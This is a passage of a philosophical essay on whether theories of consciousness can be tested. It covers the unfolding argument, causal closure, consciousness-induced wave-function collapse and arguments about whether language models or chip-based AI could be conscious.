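Independence seems equally far from how human brains work, because it allows any internal data to accompany any report, whereas a person's brain activity causes their reports. Kleiner and Hoel accept that there could be a case between the two extremes, which they call "lenient dependency", but say they know of no theory or method of testing that fits it. Ordinary experiments on people look like a good candidate, because the activity that a theory cites usually influences what a person reports without guaranteeing it.

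The argument from independence also requires researchers to treat identical reports alike, whatever kind of system gives them. Papineau would reject line 4 for the silicon double, because he doesn't infer from its report of pain that it is in pain.

Kleiner and Hoel give two reasons against restricting tests to humans. One is that we could then learn nothing about consciousness from the reports and behaviour of other creatures, although researchers already study octopuses. This objection seems too strong, because we can give a creature's behaviour less weight the more its brain differs from ours, without ignoring it.

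Their other reason is that changes within a human brain, such as those a magnetic pulse produces, might alter a theory's prediction without altering the report. They are right, but such a substitution is an ordinary test. If a pulse stopped the feedback in a woman's visual cortex and she still described a picture in detail, that would be good evidence against recurrent processing theory. Nobody can know in advance whether she would.

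### Where closure comes in

In Kleiner and Hoel's framework, the physical state of a system determines all the data, including the reports. They trace this partly to "general physicalist assumptions", and they mention giving up closure as one way out of the dilemma. If a theory implies that experiences change physical events, researchers can test its predictions about those events instead of only comparing predicted experiences with reported ones.

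Giving up causal closure wouldn't rule out systems that are built differently but give the same reports. Suppose a non-physical mind helps to move a woman's tongue. An engineer could still try to build a network that gives the same answers, because it wouldn't have to produce them in the same way. But a physiologist who looked inside both might find neurons in the woman that fired without enough physical input, and nothing similar in the network. The theory that predicted this difference would then have support that didn't come from her reports.

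| Argument | Held fixed | Varied | Where it needs epistemic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papineau's silicon double | Causal structure and reports | The material | To ensure that both accounts of pain predict the same words |
| Unfolding | Inputs and outputs | The wiring | To rule out evidence from physical effects of experience inside the system |
| Kleiner and Hoel, independent data | Reports | Internal data and the predicted experience | To rule out the same evidence |

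Papineau also needs ontological closure to argue that humans with similar brains have similar experiences. Neither of the other two arguments relies on it to establish that substitutes exist.

All three arguments compare different physical systems. Kleiner and Hartmann prove that theories which respect closure allow the same data, and their theorem keeps every physical event the same and changes only the theory. It therefore applies even to a single ordinary woman in a scanner, so a researcher still has to answer it after dismissing silicon doubles and unfolded brains as too remote to matter.

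### Whether reports are the only evidence

Several defenders of causal structure theories reply that the unfolding argument allows researchers too little evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun want to move beyond functionalism and behaviourism in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they base theories on conscious experience itself and think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with a sealed box.

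Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), argue that the unfolding argument proves too much, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different wiring can. For example, a program can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items or by dividing it into smaller lists, and the result is the same. A more extreme example is Block's Blockhead, a machine that converses like a person by looking up each reply in a vast table.

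If identical behaviour made it unscientific to say that wiring matters to consciousness, it would be equally unscientific to say that the algorithm matters. That would exclude functionalist theories, including GNWT. Usher and colleagues add that cognitive scientists do find out which processes produce people's behaviour, so the reasoning must be flawed.

Supporters of the unfolding argument have replied that a look-up table also has a global workspace, if one defines the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues answer that the table and the workspace are different algorithms, and that only a behaviourist would count them as the same. They seem right, but their comparison with cognitive science is weaker. A psychologist who wants to know how someone sorts a list can learn a lot by looking inside the brain. Looking inside an unfolded brain would show that it lacked feedback, which everyone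 already accepts, but not whether that lack mattered to experience.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the appeal to experience counts against IIT. They say that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal, so people can't trust even their own reports of it, although IIT's axioms are supposed to come from such reports.

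The charge of epiphenomenalism doesn't follow from unfolding. An electric motor could move a car just as well as a petrol engine does, but the petrol engine still moves the car it is in. Similarly, the feedback in a woman's brain can help cause her report even if an implant without feedback could have caused the same one. It is fair, though, to make the milder charge that if IIT is true, a system's reports are not enough to show whether it is conscious.

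Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the dilemma to language models whose connections no longer change after training. Such a model has nearly the same inputs and outputs as a very wide network with a single hidden layer, and that network has the same inputs and outputs as an enormous look-up table. Hoel thinks that only an unfalsifiable theory could count the table as conscious. A theory that counted the model but not the table as conscious would fail, because the two give the same outputs. He assumes that some testable theory of consciousness is true, and concludes that these models aren't conscious. He argues that the disproof may not apply to humans, because their brains never stop learning, so a fixed table can't be substituted for them. He cites a 2025 paper, co-written by Schurger, which found that a network with feedback and changeable connections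 can't be unfolded into a fixed feedforward one. His disproof depends on treating outputs as the only evidence about language models, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a system's internal workings are also evidence.

### Improving the measurements

Even without silicon doubles, testing may not settle which theory is right. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, points out that the main theories pick out different processes, such as broadcasting, self-monitoring and integration. These processes are all real, so research on each can make progress. Everyone more or less trusts reports in clear cases, but an experiment that could decide between the theories would probably involve an unclear case. Researchers would then reasonably rely on their own theories to judge whether the subject was conscious, and further tests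 might increase their disagreement.

A winning theory might also leave many questions unanswered. For example, information travels widely through a garden snail's nervous system, but GNWT doesn't specify whether that is enough for a global workspace.

McKilliam asks only for an explanation that lets people predict and control what they are studying, which is what philosophers of science usually accept. Philosophers of mind often want more, namely an explanation from which the facts about experience follow logically. McKilliam thinks researchers may struggle to achieve even the more modest aim.

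One alternative is to improve the measurements before choosing a theory. People once judged temperature only by touch. They noticed that liquids expanded when things felt hotter, inferred that temperature caused both, and eventually trusted thermometers more than their skin. McKilliam calls this process "epistemic iteration", a term from the philosopher Hasok Chang.

Consciousness researchers could start with clear cases of consciousness and look for abilities that accompany reported experience. These seem to include overriding a primed response and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had the same abilities, and lost them under the same conditions as people do, that would be evidence that fish are conscious. Researchers could also use such evidence to correct people's reports. In people who report mental imagery, the imagery tends to affect pupil size and make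 frightening stories more frightening. Someone who reported vivid images but showed neither effect might be mistaken.

This approach offers an answer to the unfolding argument's fourth premise. Researchers could come to treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness after finding that it goes with reports and these other abilities in clear cases, so they needn't treat it as one at the outset.

Researchers disagree about whether to start from what people report or from how they perform. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well about what is there. Researchers who give more weight to reports conclude that this vision is unconscious. Those who give more weight to performance may conclude that it is conscious but faint, and that the patients are reluctant to say they see anything.

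McKilliam compares this to Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero, which starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. If the curve crosses zero twice, the first guess can determine which crossing the method finds. The people who developed thermometers were measuring a single quantity, but there may be several different things near what we call consciousness.

Even if researchers agreed on a starting point, better measurements wouldn't settle whether Papineau's double is in pain. Its structure would allow it to override primed responses and notice changed patterns as a human does, so it would pass every test of these abilities whether pain was P or S.

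## Theories on which consciousness changes physical events

Better measurements of consciousness can't distinguish two theories that agree about every neuron, because the measurements still start from what people report, and the theories also agree about every report. To address this, Kleiner and Hartmann recommend a theory on which experience, whether physical or not, helps determine the reports. They accept that such a theory must "enter the realm of natural science".

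A theory on which consciousness changes physical events is attractive because it would make physical predictions of its own, which researchers could in principle test without trusting what the woman says about the tomato.

### Dynamical relevance

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, define the property that these theories attribute to consciousness. Consciousness is dynamically relevant, relative to a given physical theory, if it makes a system's states evolve differently from how that theory predicts. They illustrate this with a theory that predicts a car's path from the forces on its steering wheel and pedals, leaving out the load in the boot and the colour of the seats. A heavy box in the boot would change the car's path but the colour of the seats wouldn't, so of the two, only the load is dynamically relevant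 relative to that theory.

In symbols, let k_T be the course a system takes according to a physical theory T. Let k_M|_T be the course it takes according to a theory of consciousness M, described in T's terms. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to M, with respect to T, if and only if

the system is conscious in k_M ⇒ k_M|_T ≠ k_T.

A second definition concerns the actual world. Consciousness really is dynamically relevant only if, according to the true theory of consciousness, it is dynamically relevant with respect to at least one physical theory.

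Neither definition mentions what consciousness is made of. A non-physical mind that made neurons fire would satisfy both, and so would a physical property that gave whole brains causal powers their parts lack. Kleiner and Ludwig also include theories on which consciousness is a physical function that a system without consciousness would lack. They count the workspace theory (GNWT) among these because a brain with a workspace processes information differently from a brain without one.

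That last example seems to confuse two ways of making a difference. Removing the workspace from a brain would change what the brain did. But neuroscientists already include the workspace's neurons in their account, so if GNWT is true, the brain does just what a complete neuroscience would predict. GNWT therefore doesn't meet the formal definition, and only theories that meet it make new physical predictions.

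The same confusion weakens their main argument for dynamical relevance, which is that a key press can be evidence of an experience only if it depends on the experience. An identity theorist can agree that the key press depends on the experience without supposing that any neuron behaves differently than neuroscience predicts.

### Consciousness and quantum collapse

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, develop a theory that does meet the formal definition. In quantum mechanics, an electron can be in a superposition of two places, a state that gives some weight to each. The superposition evolves smoothly until someone measures the electron's position, and then the electron always turns up in one place. Physicists call this sudden change collapse, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. The standard theory doesn't define what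 counts as a measurement.

Wigner suggested in 1961 that consciousness changes how quantum systems evolve. He imagined a friend who observes a quantum system and waits for Wigner to ask about the result. If ordinary quantum evolution applied to the friend, the friend would be in a superposition of having seen each result until Wigner asked, which Wigner thought "absurd".

In Chalmers and McQueen's theory, consciousness resists superposition. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of left and right. A detector that registers the electron and displays the result enters the superposition too. When a woman looks at the display, her eyes and the early stages of her visual system also enter it. The superposition collapses when it reaches the brain states that correlate with her experiences. She sees "left" or "right", and the detector and the electron take on the matching state.

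Chalmers and McQueen point out that many physicists dismiss the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function because it sounds dualist, while many philosophers reject dualism because physics leaves no gap for a non-physical mind to fill. But collapse seems to be such a gap. Neither objection has much force against someone who accepts both dualism and this account of collapse. Chalmers and McQueen are exploring the theory rather than endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, on which collapse never happens.

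### Why constant observation would freeze the mind

The simplest version of the theory forbids superpositions of experience altogether. It fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing.

A hypothetical system, if left alone, would pass from state 1 to state 2 in one second, through superpositions that give more and more weight to state 2. If someone checks which state it is in ten times at equal intervals during that second, each check will probably return it to state 1, and there is a 78% chance that all ten will. With a hundred checks, the chance rises to about 98%. With continuous checking, the system never leaves state 1.

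A complete ban on superposed experiences has the same effect as continuous measurement. An unconscious person could never wake up, and consciousness could never appear in a universe that began without it.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superposed experiences but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which superpositions of matter collapse gradually whether or not anyone is looking. Pearle compares the process to two gamblers who bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has everything. A gambler who starts with $60 of the $100 wins 60% of the time. Similarly, the weights in a superposition fluctuate until one takes over, with the probability that the Born rule requires. The equation is

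dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ.

Here ψ is the quantum state and the term with H gives its ordinary evolution. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average value in the current state, dW is random noise, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If A already has a definite value, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and only the ordinary evolution remains.

To fill in A, they need a mathematical theory of consciousness, and they use integrated information theory (IIT) as an example. They use the "Q-shape", IIT's mathematical description of what an experience is like, rather than phi. Seeing a blue screen and seeing a green one may involve the same phi, and a superposition of the two would then never collapse. With Q-shapes, the more the two superposed shapes differ, the faster the collapse.

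This avoids the freezing problem if λ is small enough to let experiences change and large enough to give measurements definite results. But it brings back superpositions of experiences, which Wigner found absurd. People would often be in slight or very brief ones, and Chalmers and McQueen admit that it is unclear what this would be like, or whether it is even possible. They suggest that nobody could notice or report it.

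### What would count as a test

A system in a superposition can produce interference, as light does when it passes through two slits. Collapse destroys the interference. To test whether consciousness causes collapse, physicists would put a conscious system into a superposition of two experiences, isolate it from its surroundings, and look for interference. If they found it, consciousness would not have collapsed the state, or at least not quickly.

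No one is close to being able to do this with a person. When Chalmers and McQueen wrote, the largest objects to have shown interference of this kind were molecules of about 2,000 atoms. But IIT attributes a little consciousness to some very simple systems, including a "dyad" of two units that swap states at every step. A quantum computer might be able to put a dyad into a superposition of two states with different Q-shapes. Physicists had already built a quantum gate that both swaps and doesn't swap two bits, but it lacks the two-way feedback that IIT requires.

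Chalmers and McQueen think it would be "foolhardy" to bet against such superpositions appearing in larger and larger systems. If one appeared in a dyad, it would refute the combination of IIT and fast collapse. Supporters could then propose a slower collapse, say that only systems above some level of phi are conscious, or replace IIT. So each precise version of the theory is testable, but the general idea could survive even if many versions failed.

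In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023), McQueen, Durham and Müller describe how to build the dyad from two photons in a loop of crossed optical cables, with each photon's polarisation standing for 0 or 1. Their analysis also shows how much the test depends on details of IIT. The dyad is integrated only if its units are the two places through which the photons pass. If its units are the photons themselves, each keeps its own state and the pair isn't integrated. The version of IIT in the collapse theory gives the dyad's four states different Q-shapes, but the newest version gives all four the same structure, and hence the same experience, so there would be no difference in experience to cause a collapse.

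Their main result concerns the equation with a single quantity A, which gives each state one number and makes the speed of collapse depend on the gap between the numbers. On one natural measure, the experiences of two dyad states differ by 2 if one unit differs and by 4 if both do. If state 00 is at 0 and state 11 is at 4, then states 01 and 10 must both be at 2, because each has to be 2 away from both 00 and 11. With no gap between 01 and 10, a superposition of them would never collapse, even though their experiences differ by 4 and it should collapse as fast as any.

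The equation can include several quantities, but it then becomes complicated very quickly. According to the formula in Chalmers and McQueen's paper, a system of *n* units needs 2^(2n+1) × (2^n − 1) quantities, which is 96 for the dyad and more than two billion for ten units. McQueen and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on claims that IIT-based collapse theories are especially easy to test. No run of the dyad experiment seems to have been published.

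### Experiments with human observers

Other researchers have tested the broader idea that observation by a conscious being causes collapse. Radin (2025), in *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference*, sent optical devices to 47 people with experience in focusing their attention. They alternated between watching and not watching a feedback signal from one part of an interference pattern, while the device also recorded another part that nobody watched. The combined data supported none of his three preregistered hypotheses. In an exploratory analysis, interference declined relative to the unwatched part while people were watching (p = 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴), with no such difference when they weren't (p = 0.77).

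The exploratory result needs a replication with the analysis specified beforehand, because a tiny p-value doesn't rule out faulty equipment or a pattern chosen after the fact. The result also wouldn't support Chalmers and McQueen's theory in particular. The participants weren't in a superposition of experiences that the experiment could check for interference, and on that theory collapse follows the usual quantum probabilities, so watching a signal shouldn't weaken the interference pattern.

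The experiments in *Do Cats Collapse the Wave Function?* use psychology instead of optics. A Geiger counter next to uranium ore generated digits, which a computer later flashed for 50 milliseconds each, too briefly for participants to see consciously. After each flash, participants saw a second digit and said whether it was odd or even. People usually answer faster when both digits are odd or both are even. The experimenter had looked at a third of the flashed digits beforehand, a cat had been in the room while the counter generated another third, and the rest were unobserved.

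| Who observed the hidden digits | How much faster people answered when the digits matched |
|---|---|
| The experimenter | 44 milliseconds |
| The cat | 11 milliseconds |
| Nobody | 31 milliseconds |

These figures come from the first experiment, which had six participants. The reported difference between observed and unobserved digits (44 versus 21 milliseconds) depends on combining the last two rows. Digits that nobody had observed still had a strong effect, stronger than that of digits the cat had heard.

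The predicted difference between the groups also does not follow from a collapse theory like Chalmers and McQueen's. An unobserved digit would be in a superposition of definite digits, each of which would affect the participant in the ordinary way. Whenever collapse occurred, it would select one of these outcomes with the usual probability. Average response times should therefore be the same whether or not anyone had looked at the digit.

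### Where integrated information theory stands

Kleiner and Hartmann say that without the added law of collapse, IIT's mathematics does not imply that consciousness changes anything. But IIT's supporters hold that only what has causal power exists, and that consciousness certainly exists, so they have to give it causal power. Kleiner and Ludwig think the theory's mathematics doesn't fit its metaphysics, and that its supporters should revise the mathematics to make consciousness dynamically relevant.

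Integrated information theory (IIT) may be compatible with the causal closure of the physical. In IIT, a system has causal power to the extent that its present state constrains its past and future states. Researchers calculate this power from the probabilities that one physical state will follow another. A brain can have a great deal of causal power in this sense while every neuron behaves as neuroscientists expect.

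It is harder to say whether IIT's supporters can accept ontological closure, because Kim's exclusion problem leaves them few options. They can't say that experience has no effects, since by their own standard it then wouldn't exist. They also resist identifying experience with the neurons that support it, because they regard it as irreducible to those neurons. If they say that the neurons and the experience are each sufficient for the same effects, it is hard to show that the experience contributes anything. A supporter willing to give up physicalism could deny closure, which is consistent with IIT's mathematics.

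Denying ontological closure wouldn't necessarily lead to any new prediction. Lowe imagined a non-physical cause that always accompanies a certain physical cause, where the effect requires both. Observers would see only the physical cause followed by the effect, and would naturally think the physical cause was sufficient. If experience were a cause of this kind, ontological closure would be false, but IIT would still obey epistemic closure. So IIT's supporters can attribute real causal power to consciousness without providing the kind of theory that Kleiner and Hartmann want, which would require an additional law, such as the one about collapse.

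### An argument about computer hardware

Kleiner and Ludwig use dynamical relevance to argue about artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers check a processor's design before manufacture and test the finished chip to make sure it carries out exactly the computation they specified.

1. This checking excludes or suppresses anything that would change a processor's computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something changes the system's computation.
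3. AI systems run on processors that engineers have checked in this way.
4. Therefore, if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

The conclusion holds only if consciousness changes physical events, so someone who thinks that experience leaves the physical world unchanged can accept the whole argument and still believe that a chatbot is conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig add that if an AI system says it is conscious, this can't be *because* it is conscious.

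Kleiner and Ludwig consider several objections. Real chips sometimes make errors, but these are mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness would presumably be systematic. Quantum computers might be an exception if consciousness is connected with measurement. A processor designed to produce random results would also let consciousness influence which result occurred, as long as the overall probabilities stayed the same. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this is enough freedom, but consciousness has no more than this in Chalmers and McQueen's main model of the brain, where collapse follows the Born rule.

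A more serious objection to the second premise is that consciousness might disturb the electrons in a chip without ever turning a 0 into a 1. Kleiner and Ludwig exclude this possibility by assuming that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. IIT's supporters would reject that assumption, because they think a system's physical structure matters. They could hold that a certain chip is conscious and also computes exactly what its designers intended.

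The proof also relies on Kleiner and Ludwig's doubtful claim that if consciousness makes a system depart from a higher-level theory, it must also make the system depart from any more basic theory. Their own example of the car suggests otherwise. A loaded car departs from the theory that leaves out loads, but it obeys Newtonian mechanics, which includes them. Consciousness might similarly be a physical process that a simple model of neurons leaves out and quantum physics includes. It would then be dynamically relevant with respect to the simple model, but a computer might run the same process as part of its program without departing from its specification.

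The argument is therefore strongest against views on which consciousness changes the computation. It poses little problem for functionalists, who identify consciousness with some of the computation.

### Whether physics would absorb the discovery

If physicists built the dyad and the interference disappeared at the predicted rate, they would probably add a law to quantum mechanics that differences in Q-shape cause collapse. Every term in the new law would be physical, since they can calculate a Q-shape from a system's physical states. Chalmers and McQueen describe a similar materialist version of their theory, with a fundamental law about a complex physical property and "nothing nonphysical".

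They also describe a dualist version, in which the experience causes the collapse and the physical correlate only accompanies the experience. No experiment could distinguish the two versions if experience and correlate always occur together. People would behave the same way in a world of "quantum zombies", where the correlate caused the collapse and nobody was conscious.

Whether the discovery would refute ontological closure therefore depends on what "physical" means. If it means whatever physics comes to include, closure would survive by definition. If it means non-mental at the most basic level, closure would be false on the dualist version and true on the materialist one, and the experiment would not show which version was right. Chalmers and McQueen argue that anyone who already thinks consciousness is fundamental should prefer the dualist version, because it puts a fundamental property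 into a fundamental law and gives consciousness the causal role people expect it to have. This argument does not apply to physicalists, who do not think consciousness is fundamental.

Some discoveries would be harder to incorporate into physics. Chalmers and McQueen mention, without much enthusiasm, the possibility that the experience of choosing makes intelligent actions more likely than the Born rule allows. If brains showed such a bias, and physicists could find no physical quantity that predicted when it occurred, they could not write a physical law for it. They could still hope to find one later, but until then a dualist would have the better explanation.

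Absorption also limits how much Kleiner and Hartmann's remedy can help. Once the law of collapse belongs to physics, supporters of every theory of consciousness can adopt it. A supporter of GNWT could accept that differences in Q-shape collapse quantum states but deny that Q-shapes have anything to do with experience. They would then expect the same data as a supporter of IIT, so experiments would again be unable to distinguish the two theories.

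The experiment would still be some evidence for IIT, because its supporters would have predicted the collapse from a theory about experience, while GNWT's supporters would have to treat it as a coincidence. The coincidence would be more striking if Q-shapes also matched what people say they experience. But researchers would have to rely on reports again to establish that match. Without the match, physicists might have found only a strange new law about feedback.
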